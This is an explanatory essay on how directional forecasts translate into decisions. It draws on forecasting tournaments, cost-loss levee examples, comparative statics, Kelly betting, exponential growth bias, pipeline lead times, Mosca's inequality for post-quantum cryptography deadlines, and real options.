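Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people neglect the deadline because they answer an easier question. When asked for the probability that a regime will fall within six months, they judge how fragile it is instead. Fragility doesn't depend on the deadline, so their answer doesn't change with it. The ordinary forecasters seem to have made a directional forecast, that Assad would go, and then put a probability on it. Assad fell in December 2024, more than nine years after the tournament ended.

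Mistakes in combining yearly risks grow larger over long windows. At a 1% risk of nuclear war each year, the chance of at least one war in a century is 63.4%. Adding the yearly risks gives 100%, and averaging them gives 1%.

Superforecasters seem to have learnt to avoid this. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) count sensitivity to scope, which covers size and region as well as time, among the skills superforecasters acquired during the tournament. According to Kokotajlo, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate in all four years than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, far more than luck would explain.

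### "If" and "when" as separate questions

The answer to a tournament question such as "Will Assad fall within six months?" depends on both whether something will happen and when. Rick Parenté and colleagues scored forecasts of whether and when separately in experiments published in 1984. They used the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation devised in the 1950s. A panel of experts answers a questionnaire anonymously, sees a summary of everyone's answers, and answers again. After two or three rounds, the organiser takes the average or median as the panel's forecast. In many Delphi studies, the experts give a date, such as the year by which an event has a 50% chance of having happened.

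Rowe and Wright review studies of Delphi panels in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*. In most of the studies, the final round was more accurate than the first, or than the average of people who had never interacted. Twelve studies favoured Delphi, two found no substantial difference and two found that it did worse. In one of the twelve, by Parenté and colleagues, the panels' forecasts of when an event would happen improved from round to round, but their forecasts of whether it would happen did not.

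The likely reason is that dates have more room to improve. If one panellist says 1990 and another says 2050, both can move towards the middle, which makes wild guesses less extreme. A panel split between yes and no has no middle to move to. The finding concerns only improvement, so the panels weren't necessarily better at dates than at yes or no. They may have started out much worse on dates.

The improvement may not have come from seeing what others thought. Rowe and Wright cite the same experiments as evidence that feedback added nothing, or even did harm, compared with asking people again. They blame the kind of feedback, which was usually an average with no reasons attached. In their own experiment, people who read the other panellists' reasons changed their forecasts less often, but their changes tended to move them closer to the truth.

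This evidence is limited because many panels in Delphi research consisted of students, and the laboratory versions left out much of the original method. Rowe and Wright also cite two findings from wider research that bear on size and date. People make their ranges for uncertain quantities too narrow, and experts are more useful for judging where things stand now than for predicting how they will change.

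### Too slow on AI, too fast on hydrogen

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament makes it easiest to judge direction and pace separately, because many of its questions asked for a number on a given date. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October with 169 people, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. Participants stopped updating their answers on 31 October 2022, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a month before ChatGPT was released.

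Of the 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, lists those with the largest surprises. For the four AI results, it shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome. MATH is a test of competition mathematics, MMLU is a set of exam questions across many subjects, and QuALITY is a test of understanding long texts.

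| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top AI score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | Happened |
| Top AI score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | Happened |
| Top AI score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | Happened |
| AI at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | Happened in July 2025 |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
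| CO₂ captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The superforecasters gave the four AI results an average probability of 9.7%, and the domain experts gave them 24.6%. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all four happening. But the same progress in AI drove all four, so they are closer to one surprise than to four.

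The errors in the AI forecasts were all about pace. The best score on a benchmark can't fall, so a forecast that it would rise was almost sure to be right and needed no skill. The Olympiad question asked for the year in which AI would win a gold medal, and the superforecasters put nearly all their probability on dates later than the actual one. A policymaker who knew only that AI would get better at mathematics would have been right about the direction but had no warning that the gold medal was less than three years away.

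The median carbon capture forecasts were 32 and 60 times too high. Here too the direction was easy to predict, because a technology that starts close to zero has almost no room to decline.

Hydrogen is harder to classify because its price can rise or fall. A cost of $7.50 might mean that the price fell more slowly than people expected or that it rose, and only the first would be purely an error of pace. In both cases, a company that planned around $3.50 would have paid more than twice what it expected.

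In every row of the table, the domain experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Decades earlier, Tetlock's experts had also leaned towards expecting change. No single correction would have repaired all the forecasts, because expecting everything sooner would have improved those on AI but made those on hydrogen and carbon capture worse.

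Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of tournament participants. But as individuals, neither the superforecasters nor the experts beat the no-change forecast or trend extrapolation. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this pooled forecast beat the no-change forecast, and no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

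The two benchmarks did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A benchmark can win on average on such questions and still miss the few large moves that matter most to someone who has to prepare. The averages don't show how the trend rule did on the four AI results alone.

### Ten and 25 years ahead

Nearly all of these results come from questions that ran for a few years at most. Tetlock has one small set of longer forecasts, collected in 1988 and 1997. He could finish scoring them only in 2022. Thirteen people took part in the first round and 34 in the second. They estimated how likely particular countries were to openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The second group also did this for changes to national borders. The researchers picked countries for which a change was plausible but far from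 certain.

The nuclear forecasts can show what the date adds. North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, so for someone answering in 1988 the right answers were no, no and yes. We can use the Brier score to compare two hypothetical forecasters who agree that North Korea will probably have the bomb within 25 years.

| Forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
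| Ignores the window | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.29 |
| Adjusts for the window | 10% | 20% | 60% | 0.07 |

The two forecasters are equally right about the direction and the final outcome. The dates alone make the first forecaster's score about four times as bad.

On the nuclear questions, both the specialists and the other forecasters beat a forecast of no change. A country changed its nuclear status in 1 of 42 cases within five years, 4 of 42 within ten and 5 of 42 within 25. The no-change forecast gives every change a probability of zero, so its Brier score equals the share of cases in which a change occurred, which averages about 0.08 across the three periods. The nuclear specialists averaged 0.034 and the other forecasters 0.057. At 10 and 25 years, the specialists also beat a benchmark given the true base rates in advance, by a wide margin.

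Specialists on borders had no such advantage. They averaged 0.097 and the non-specialists 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although both groups beat the base rates. People overestimated how often countries would go nuclear and underestimated how often borders would change, though the underestimate was statistically clear only over five years.

On both topics, accuracy fell the further ahead the forecasts were, and it fell about two and a half times faster on borders. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because more changes happen in 25 years than in five and there is more to get wrong. A rising error therefore doesn't by itself mean that the forecasters lost their advantage over the benchmarks.

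Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the study can support only limited conclusions. The samples were tiny, the forecasters had to hurry, and the scale went up in steps of ten percentage points, so people had to round a 3% risk down to zero. About 65% of answers were zero. The study is still useful as a counterexample to the claim that nobody can forecast politics beyond a few years. It found that forecasters could say which countries were more likely to change within a long window, though they didn't have to name the year.

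### Questions that tournaments leave out

Tournament organisers avoid easy questions because everyone would get them right. IARPA's organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%, and Tetlock looked for long-range questions that were neither hopeless nor obvious. A question such as "Will an ageing population need more hospital care in ten years?" would be too easy to include. Experts' poor results in tournaments are therefore weak evidence about such forecasts, which may be very safe because the cause is already in place.

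Harder directional claims with no date don't enter tournaments either, since nobody could score them, so there is no good estimate of how often the undated claims that people act on turn out to be right. Even a precise long-range forecast can be impossible to check, as Open Philanthropy points out, for example because a government agency has stopped measuring the quantity. Deadlines may also change how people think. A superforecaster who has spent years being scored on dated questions has practice at thinking about time windows that a minister or chief executive who hears "demand will rise" usually lacks.

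It is also unclear how well a good short-run record predicts accuracy over longer periods. In *Expert Political Judgment*, the people who did best on short-term forecasts also did best on longer ones, but the longer ones ran for only about five years. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100, so a decision-maker couldn't have used it to choose which long-range view to trust. None of the remaining 134 questions resolves until 2030.

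## When does the direction alone settle what to do?

A town council or a clinic manager who hears only that something will rise has to decide whether that is enough to act on.

### Two towns on a rising river

Suppose hydrologists are 95% sure that a river's largest flood in the next 30 years will be higher than its largest in the last 30. A town on the river has a levee that can hold back 1.3 times the old record, and the hydrologists put the chance of a flood above that level at 10%. Raising the levee would cost €20 million. A flood that overtopped the existing levee would do €100 million of damage.

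Weather forecasters use the cost-loss model for decisions like this. It compares the costs of two choices in two possible futures:

| | Flood above 1.3 times the record | No such flood |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the levee | €20 million | €20 million |
| Leave it | €100 million | nothing |

If the town raises the levee, it pays €20 million whatever the river does. If it leaves the levee alone, its expected loss is 10% of €100 million, or €10 million, so it should not build. In general, protection pays when

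$$p > \frac{C}{L},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the damaging event, $C$ the cost of protection and $L$ the loss that protection would avoid. The ratio $C/L$ is the break-even probability. Here it is 0.2, and the 10% chance falls short of it.

A larger town downstream has the same levee and the same river, but a flood there would do €400 million of damage. Its break-even probability is 20/400, or 0.05. The expected loss is €40 million, so the larger town should build.

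Both decisions depend on how likely the river is to pass the level at which the levee fails, not on the 95% figure. A council that mistook the 95% for the chance of damage would raise the levee in both towns, and the smaller town would spend €20 million to prevent an expected loss of €10 million. The next table shows how the decision changes with the level at which the levee fails, assuming the hydrologists' uncertainty follows a bell curve that fits the 95% and the 10%.

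| Levee fails above | Chance of such a flood | Break-even 0.05 | Break-even 0.2 | Break-even 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the old record | 95% | build | build | build |
| 1.1 times the record | 75% | build | build | build |
| 1.2 times the record | 38% | build | build | don't build |
| 1.3 times the record | 10% | build | don't build | don't build |

The direction alone is enough only in the top row, where any rise causes a flood, so the chance of a rise equals the chance of a flood.

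A confident forecast of a fall is more useful. The river can't pass 1.3 times the record without rising, so damage is never more likely than a rise. If the hydrologists were 95% sure that the floods would get smaller, the chance of damage would be at most 5%, and the smaller town could leave its levee alone without knowing anything else. If they were 95% sure of a rise, the chance of damage could be anywhere from zero to 95%.

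Doctors face the same problem when a test result changes a patient's risk. If a doctor orders a biopsy only when the chance of cancer is at least 10%, a test result that raises it from 2% to 5% isn't a reason to order one.

$L$ includes only the loss that protection would prevent, so if a raised levee still let through €20 million of damage, the smaller town's break-even probability would be 20/80, or 0.25. Money is an incomplete measure of loss, so a town that a flood would destroy for good should count the damage at more than its price, which lowers the break-even probability. The model also assumes that the town can decide only once. If it could wait for a better forecast, it would have to choose when to act as well.

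### More or less of something

The levee decision is yes or no, but many other decisions are about how much, such as how many nurses to hire or how much stock to keep. Knowing the direction of a trend can be more useful for these. Economists use the term comparative statics for comparing the best choice before and after a change in circumstances. In monotone comparative statics, they look for conditions under which the best choice always moves the same way as the circumstances. Donald Topkis developed the mathematics in the 1970s, and *Monotone Comparative Statics* (Milgrom and Shannon, 1994) gives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for this.

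Take a clinic manager who is choosing a number of evening sessions a week, $a$. Each session is worth $s$, which rises with demand, but each additional session is harder to staff than the last. The weekly payoff, in hundreds of euros, is

$$s\,a - \frac{k\,a^2}{2}.$$

One more session adds about $s - ka$, so the manager should add sessions until that amount reaches zero, at $a^* = s/k$. With $s = 12$ and $k = 2$, the best number is six. It rises to seven if demand pushes $s$ up to 14, and to 12 if $s$ reaches 24. Whatever the value of $k$, a rise in $s$ never lowers the best number of sessions.

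This works because demand affects the comparison between a large number of sessions and a small one. The advantage of $a'$ sessions over a smaller number $a$ is

$$s\,(a' - a) - \frac{k\,(a'^2 - a^2)}{2},$$

which grows as $s$ grows. Shannon and Milgrom's condition is weaker than this and covers many more cases. If a larger action beats a smaller one in some state of the world, it must still beat it in every higher state. Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"*, showed that even this is more than necessary when the comparison is between just two cases. That is often the position of someone with a directional forecast, who is comparing today with a single higher future.

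Many decisions don't meet the condition. Suppose the smaller town can afford to raise its levee to hold a flood 1.5 times the old record, but no larger. If it expects a flood 1.4 times the record, raising the levee is worthwhile. If it expects one 1.8 times the record, water would go over even the raised levee, so the higher forecast makes it better to leave the levee as it is and spend the money on moving people to higher ground.

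### "Probably up" is not always an upward shift

The manager doesn't know $s$ in advance, so the best number of sessions in the example is the expected value of $s$ divided by $k$. *Monotone Comparative Statics Under Uncertainty* (Athey, 2002) works out what must be true of people's payoffs and beliefs for directional predictions to hold under uncertainty. For payoffs that meet the condition above, the best action never falls when beliefs change so that, for any two states, the odds of the higher one against the lower one rise or stay the same.

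A 95% chance that demand will rise doesn't guarantee that the manager should add sessions. Suppose $s$ is 12 today, with a 95% chance of rising to 12.5 and a 5% chance of collapsing to zero, perhaps because a hospital next door opens its own dialysis unit. The average is 11.875, so the best number of sessions falls slightly, from 6 to about 5.94. The most likely change and the average change can have opposite signs when the unlikely change is large.

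### The sign of the step and its length

Even when beliefs shift upward, the theorem gives only the direction in which the best action moves. The next table shows the manager's weekly gain or loss, in hundreds of euros, from adding sessions to the present six.

| Sessions added | $s$ falls to 10 | $s$ rises to 14 | $s$ rises to 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | +1 | +11 |
| 2 | −8 | 0 | +20 |
| 4 | −24 | −8 | +32 |

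A manager who correctly predicts a rise and adds four sessions gains 32 if the rise is large and loses 8 if it is small. Adding one session helps in both cases. For this payoff, a step in the right direction helps if it is less than twice the ideal length and does harm if it is more than twice. In the small rise, to $s = 14$, the ideal step is one session, so adding two breaks even and adding four does harm. A manager who knows only the direction should therefore take a small step.

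The theorem also assumes that the manager started from the best number of sessions. If the clinic had been running nine evening sessions when six were best, and $s$ then rose to 14, the best number would be seven, so the manager should cut two sessions even though demand has risen. An organisation that already has too much capacity can't treat a forecast of growth as a reason to expand.

### Fixed costs and large lumps

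Changing course usually costs something. Dekel, Quah and Sinander (2022) proved in *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the le Chatelier principle* that the direction of the best response stays the same under almost any such cost. With a single choice variable, like the number of sessions, the only requirement is that not changing costs the least. The result holds even if the person deciding is unsure of the costs and dislikes risk. They also found that the shape of the cost function governs how fast people should adjust.

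In their theorem, "never lower" includes "the same". Suppose that any change to the clinic's timetable costs the equivalent of 5 a week, whether the manager adds one session or six. If $s$ rises to 14, the best change would earn only 1 before that cost, so the manager should do nothing. If $s$ rises to 24, the best change would earn 36, so it is well worth making. The manager breaks even at an $s$ of about 16.5. The forecast "demand will rise" rules out a cut, but because of the fixed cost, the manager also needs to know how likely demand is to pass that level before deciding whether to expand, which is a threshold question like the levee's.

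Capacity that comes in large lumps causes a similar problem. Dekel and colleagues give an example in which the best level rises from 0 to 2, but the smallest possible increase is 3. Their payoff falls with the square of the distance from the best level, so staying at 0 lowers it by 4 and jumping to 3 lowers it by only 1. Jumping is better, even though it overshoots. If the best level had risen only to 1, the direction of change would be the same, but staying would lower the payoff by 1 and jumping would lower it by 4, so staying would be better. Dialysis wings, power stations and prisons are lumps of this kind, as are the minimum investments that small firms in poor countries often face.

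The example is also an exception to what economists call the Le Chatelier principle, that people adjust less in the short run than in the long run. Dekel and colleagues proved that the principle holds whenever a smaller change never costs more than a larger one in the same direction. Then a planner who moves step by step need never go beyond the level that will be best in the end. They also showed that when conditions keep moving the same way, a succession of short-sighted decision-makers, such as managers who each care only about their own term, will move in the same direction as a far-sighted one, but perhaps more slowly.

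### How much to stake

Investors who know which way a price will probably move still have to decide how much money to risk. J. L. Kelly, an engineer at Bell Labs, solved a simple version of this problem in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). He imagined a gambler with a private wire that reports the results of baseball games before the public hears them, but sometimes gets a result wrong. The teams are equally matched, so other people will still bet at even money. In effect, the gambler is receiving directional forecasts with a known hit rate.

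Let $q$ be the hit rate and $f$ the fraction of their money that the gambler stakes on each game. A win multiplies the money by $1 + f$ and a loss multiplies it by $1 - f$. Over many games, the average growth rate per game is

$$G = q\ln(1+f) + (1-q)\ln(1-f).$$

The growth rate is highest where $q/(1+f) = (1-q)/(1-f)$, which gives the Kelly rule, $f = 2q - 1$. With a hit rate of 60%, the gambler should stake 20% of the current bankroll each time. The table shows what happens to $25 over 300 rounds if exactly 60% of the bets win.

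| Stake each round | Growth per round | $25 after 180 wins and 120 losses |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.9% | $346 |
| 10% | +1.5% | $2,279 |
| 20% | +2.0% | $10,504 |
| 30% | +1.5% | $2,087 |
| 40% | −0.2% | $12 |
| 50% | −3.3% | less than a cent |

Every row has the same forecasts and the same 60% hit rate. Above a stake of about 39%, the gambler loses money in the long run despite usually being right, because a win doesn't make up for a loss of the same percentage. Someone who loses 40% and then wins 40% has 84% of what they started with.

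Staking 100% each round gives the highest average wealth, but that average comes from a tiny chance of winning every round and becoming extremely rich, and otherwise the gambler goes broke.

The Kelly rule requires the probability as well as the direction, and people often overestimate that probability. A gambler who believes his tips are right 70% of the time will stake 40% of his money on each even-odds bet. If the tips are right only 60% of the time, his money will slowly shrink. If he had known the correct rate, he would have staked 20%, and his money would have grown over time.

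Even people who know the exact odds find it hard to choose how much to bet. Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 people, mostly finance and economics students and young finance professionals, $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. They told the players that it would land heads 60% of the time. Winnings were capped at $250, which players learnt only when they came close to it. In simulations, about 95% of players who staked a constant 10% to 20% of their money reached the cap. Only 21% of the real players did, and 28% lost everything. Eighteen players staked all their money on a single flip, and 41 bet on tails at some point. Only five had heard of the Kelly rule for sizing bets, and two of those still did badly.

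Some of the large bets may have been more sensible than they look. *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy* (Viswanathan, 2016) showed that a player with money outside the game can rationally stake more than 20%, since losing $25 would hardly ruin them, though this can't explain the bets on tails. Kelly also conceded that if a game ends after a fixed number of rounds, the best stake depends on how the gambler weighs being broke against being rich. But a company that bets its survival on one expansion, or a household that puts all its savings into a house, is risking close to everything it has, so the warning against large stakes applies in full.

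### Right often and still losing

Wins and losses are the same size in Kelly's game, but rarely in markets. If a correct call earns $g$ and a wrong one loses $\ell$, the forecaster breaks even at a hit rate of $\ell/(g+\ell)$. Suppose a trader bets each month that nothing dramatic will happen, earning 1% in ordinary months and losing 12% in the rare others. The break-even hit rate is 12/13, or about 92%. A trader who is right in 90 months out of 100 earns 90 percentage points and loses 120, for a net loss of 30 before compounding.

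In *Accuracy versus Profitability*, Batchelor (2011) uses this distinction between ordinary small movements and occasional large ones to explain why more accurate financial forecasts can make less money. He argues that the same can happen with sales forecasts. A shop whose forecasts are right in 50 quiet weeks and wrong in the two weeks before Christmas may lose more than a shop whose forecasts are wrong in the quiet weeks and right before Christmas.

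Whether accurate forecasts make money also depends on the price paid. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a contract's price is the buyer's break-even probability. Someone who pays 90 cents and is right 88% of the time loses two cents per contract on average, while someone who pays 40 cents and is right 45% of the time gains five.

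In a February 2026 paper, Joshua Della Vedova split traders' returns into a part that came from picking the right outcome and a part that came from the price they paid, as LeCompte explains in *Prediction Versus Execution*. According to Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, the more accurate traders were not more profitable, because they usually bought after the price had moved. By then, the direction was easy to predict, but predicting it correctly earned little.

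### People see the rise and respond too little

When a forecast doesn't say how large a change will be, people have to guess. If the quantity grows exponentially, meaning by the same percentage in each period, their guesses are usually far too low.

In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people numbers or graphs that grew exponentially and asked them to continue the series by intuition. In a series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, each number is about 2.7 times the one before, and five more steps lead to about 22,000. The participants all knew that the numbers were going up, but it was not unusual for two thirds of them to give less than a tenth of the correct figure. Faster growth led to larger underestimates. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved the answers.

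In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, Stango and Zinman (2009) found the same error using surveys in which Americans estimated the interest rate implied by a loan's repayments. Someone who borrows $1,000 and repays $100 a month for a year pays $200 of interest. The yearly rate is about 35%, not the 20% that $200 on $1,000 suggests, because the borrower has the full $1,000 for only the first month. The same habit makes people underestimate how much savings will grow. At 7% a year, $1,000 becomes about $15,000 after 40 years, whereas adding a flat $70 a year gives $3,800.

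Stango and Zinman found that households that made larger errors borrowed more and saved less, even compared with otherwise similar households. This comparison can't prove that the errors caused the debts, but it fits what one would expect of people who know that debts and savings grow but misjudge by how much.

Mistaking exponential growth for linear growth matters most to someone with a capacity limit. Suppose the load on a system starts at 1% of capacity and doubles every year. After five years it is 32%, up from 16% the year before. A planner who assumes it will keep rising by 16 points a year will expect it to pass 100% in year ten, but it will do so in year seven.

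However, people who expect growth to slow down aren't always wrong. The experiments used series that followed a fixed rule, but real epidemics, markets and technologies seldom grow at a constant rate for long. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, participants underestimated progress in AI and greatly overestimated the growth of carbon capture. A planner who knows only the direction of a trend can't tell whether to guard against underestimating or overestimating its growth.

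### Where the direction is enough

The direction alone is enough to decide when the break-even point is zero change, as it was for the levee that any rise would overtop. Selling wind power is a cleaner example. The owner of a wind turbine can sell each hour's power either in an auction the day before or in a market closer to delivery. The owner only needs to know which price will be higher, because the choice is the same whether the difference is one cent or €40.

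A battery owner in the same market has a different break-even point. *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (Maciejowska, Uniejewski and Weron, 2022) describes a strategy of buying power when it is cheap and selling it later in the day, using a battery that returns 80% of the energy it takes in. If the owner buys a megawatt-hour at €50 and the price rises to €60, the battery returns 0.8 megawatt-hours worth €48, so the owner loses €2 even though the forecast of a rise was correct. The price has to rise by more than 25% before the trade makes money. Fees, taxes and wear also move the break-even point away from zero in other markets.

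Even the turbine owner, who can make each choice from the direction alone, needs more than that to choose a forecaster. Maciejowska and colleagues report that, in studies of the German and Polish markets, forecasts that more often correctly predicted which price would be higher did not necessarily earn more money. Here too, a few hours with large price differences can outweigh many with small ones.

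The direction can also be enough when people can act repeatedly in small steps that are easy to reverse. Kelly describes a gambler whose wife allows him to bet one dollar a week but not to reinvest his winnings. He should bet the whole dollar on the most favourable outcome every week. At even money, any hit rate above 50% is good enough, because a loss doesn't reduce what he can bet the next week.

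The clinic's evening sessions work in a similar way. If demand has risen by an unknown amount, the manager can add one session, see whether patients are still waiting, and add another if they are. If $s$ has risen only to 14, the manager stops after one session and has lost nothing. If it has risen to 24, the manager reaches the right number of 12 after six weekly steps, and the delay costs about €5,500 compared with adding all six sessions at once. If demand has actually fallen and $s$ is 10, the extra session costs €300 a week until the manager cancels it. After the first step, the manager relies mainly on the waiting list and hardly at all on the original forecast.

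Adjusting in small steps can be expensive or too slow. If every change to the timetable has a fixed cost, six small changes cost six times as much as one large one. If the best number of sessions rises by two a week and the manager can add only one a week, the clinic falls further behind every week, even though each change is in the right direction.

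## How early should one prepare when the date is unknown?

A town can't build a pipeline in small weekly steps, as a clinic can when it adds evening sessions. The town has to choose a start date, and a forecast that gives only the direction of a trend doesn't give one.

### A year too early, a year too late

Suppose a town's wells are slowly running dry. Engineers estimate a 10% chance that the wells will fail to meet demand within two years, a 50% chance within six years and a 90% chance within 15 years. A pipeline from a lake would take three years to build. Each year it stood finished but unneeded would cost €1 million in interest and upkeep. Each year the wells fell short without it, the town would have to spend €9 million on water from tankers.

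Let $h$ be the yearly cost of being early, $b$ the yearly cost of being late, and $F(t)$ the chance that the wells have failed by date $t$. The town plans to have the pipeline ready at $t$ and considers putting this off by one day. If the wells have failed by then, the extra day costs a day's worth of $b$. If they haven't, it saves a day's worth of $h$. On average, the delay pays as long as

$$(1 - F(t))\,h > F(t)\,b.$$

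The chance of failure grows with time, so the two sides eventually become equal, and after that every day of delay costs more than it saves. The best date to be ready, $t^*$, is therefore the one at which

$$F(t^*) = \frac{h}{h+b}.$$

With a lead time of $L$, the town should start building at $t^* - L$. The fraction on the right is a break-even probability like the levee's, but it applies to a date. The baker who makes 618 bagels while expecting to sell 500 balances the same two kinds of cost.

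The best time to start depends heavily on how the town would cope with a shortage. In each row of the table, an idle pipeline costs €1 million a year.

| How the town would cope | Cost of a year late | Be ready when the chance of failure reaches | Ready in | Start building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tankers | €9 million | 10% | year 2 | a year ago |
| Water from a neighbouring town | €1 million | 50% | year 6 | in 3 years |
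| A ban on watering gardens | €0.11 million | 90% | year 15 | in 12 years |

The direction is the same in every row, and so are the engineers' dates.

The town that relies on tankers has missed its best starting date, so it should start today. If the chance of failure grows evenly between the engineers' dates, starting a year late adds only about €0.5 million to the expected cost. Assuming the need will arise on the median date and aiming for year 6 would add about €8 million.

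That town needs only the 10th percentile from the engineers. If they now thought the wells might last 50 years instead of 15, but kept the 10% chance of failure within two years, the town should still start today. The early end of a range is hard to estimate, though. Research on expert panels has found that people tend to make their ranges too narrow, so the real 10th percentile may be earlier than the engineers think.

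### Watching the wells

The formula assumes that the town fixes its date today and sticks to it. The town that would buy water from its neighbour can do better if it can watch the wells. At the outset, the wells have a 20% chance of failing by year 3 and a 50% chance of failing by year 6. If they are still full at year 3, the chance that they will fail by year 6, when a pipeline started in year 3 would be ready, is (50 − 20)/(100 − 20), or 37.5%. That is below the break-even point of 50%, so the town should wait and reassess later. If the wells fail in the meantime, it can start building immediately and buy water for three years.

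The tanker town shouldn't wait. The chance that its wells fail during the three years of construction is already 20%, twice its break-even probability.

Watching for signs that it is time to prepare helps only if people can see those signs. A government that built a machine able to read other countries' messages, for example, would have strong reason to keep it secret.

### Mosca's inequality

Large quantum computers would break the public-key cryptography that computers use to agree on secret keys over open networks and to sign documents. Mosca (2015) argued in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* that organisations need to replace this cryptography before such machines exist, and sooner still if their data must stay secret for a long time. An adversary can copy encrypted data today and decrypt it once such a machine exists.

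Mosca's rule compares three lengths of time. Let $x$ be the number of years that the data must stay secret, $y$ the years it takes to replace the encryption, and $z$ the years until a quantum computer can break the old methods. An organisation is in trouble if

$$x + y > z.$$

Suppose that in 2015 a hospital needed five years to change its encryption and had to keep each record secret for ten. The last records it encrypted the old way, in 2020, would have to stay secret until 2030. If the machine arrived in 2026, an adversary could read those records for four years while they still had to be secret. To prevent this, the hospital would have to finish the change ten years before the machine arrives, so the secrecy period adds to the lead time.

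Nobody knows $z$. Utimaco's *What is the Mosca-theorem?*, an explainer by a seller of encryption products, quotes the odds Mosca gave in April 2015: 1 in 7 that a quantum computer would break some fundamental public-key method by 2026, and 1 in 2 by 2031. The hospital's $x + y$ is 15 years, so in 2015 it had a year to spare if the break came at the median date, 16 years away, but was already four years late if it came at the earlier date, 11 years away.

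The cost formula gives the date to use. If being a year late costs six times as much as being a year early, the break-even point is a 1 in 7 chance. A hospital that thought exposed patient records would make being late even more costly than that should have started at once, without working out whether the median was 2031 or 2051.

An early bound on the date is useful only with a probability attached. A machine could conceivably exist tomorrow, and if that possibility were enough to act on, anyone applying the inequality would have to treat everything as urgent.

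### The official deadlines

Governments have been setting earlier deadlines. The previous US target for the whole federal government was 2035, according to The Hacker News (2026). In June, the White House executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) replaced it with deadlines four to five years sooner for civilian agencies' most sensitive systems. The order cites the risk that adversaries will collect data now and decrypt it later.

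National security systems follow separate rules. Otto (2026), *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, gives the date for those systems and for Google. *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*, a list kept by GSMA, the mobile phone industry's trade body, gives the date for Australia.

| Who | What must happen | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases use quantum-resistant methods | 1 January 2027 |
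| Google | The company finishes its own switch | 2029 |
| Australia | The country completes its transition | 2030 |
| US civilian agencies, most sensitive systems | Agencies replace the methods for agreeing on keys | 31 December 2030 |
| US civilian agencies, most sensitive systems | Agencies replace digital signatures | 31 December 2031 |

The US standards agency, NIST, has also finalised a report that deprecates the two main families of old methods after 2030 (Ivezic, 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*). NIST's guidance to agencies covers which systems to change first (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*).

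The order gives no reason for allowing signatures an extra year, but Mosca's inequality suggests one. An adversary can copy a secret today and read it later, but can't forge a signature until a working machine exists, so $x$ is close to zero for most signatures.

Moving early costs money and is also risky, because the replacement methods are young and may prove weaker than they looked. An agency that switches in 2027 may have to switch again. Days before the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, issued its advice in December 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed a method that weakens the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two standards at the centre of the government's plan. Anthropic said the method doesn't break either standard in practice, but that the company is now "somewhat less confident in the math" over the long run.

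The NSA nevertheless told the operators of national security systems to move faster. It also stressed that the ability to replace encryption matters as much as its strength, because equipment bought now may rely on the same methods for years. In the model, this ability lowers $h$, since a wrong early choice does less harm if an agency can undo it. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was more cautious. Otto quotes him urging organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, but recommending a "measured approach" for most users.

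### The value of waiting

The pipeline will eventually be useful unless the wells recover. Other investments may turn out to be mistakes, and waiting has the further advantage that the investor may find this out before paying. Economists call the right to invest later a real option, by analogy with a financial option, which gives its owner the right to buy a share at a set price.

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explains this with a factory that makes widgets. Siddiqui (2011) works through a version of the example in the lecture notes *TIØ 1*. The factory costs $1,600, takes no time to build and makes one widget a year forever at no running cost. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal odds, and then stay there. The interest rate is 10%, so $200 a year forever, starting next year, is worth $2,000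 today.

Building now costs $1,600 and brings in $200 at once and an expected $2,000 later, for a profit of $600. Under the usual rule of investing whenever expected profit is positive, the firm should build. But it could wait a year and build only if the price rises. It would then pay $1,600 next year, which is worth $1,455 today, for sales worth $3,000.

| | Price rises to $300 | Price falls to $100 | Average |
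|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | +$1,600 | −$400 | +$600 |
| Wait, and build only after a rise | +$1,545 | $0 | +$773 |

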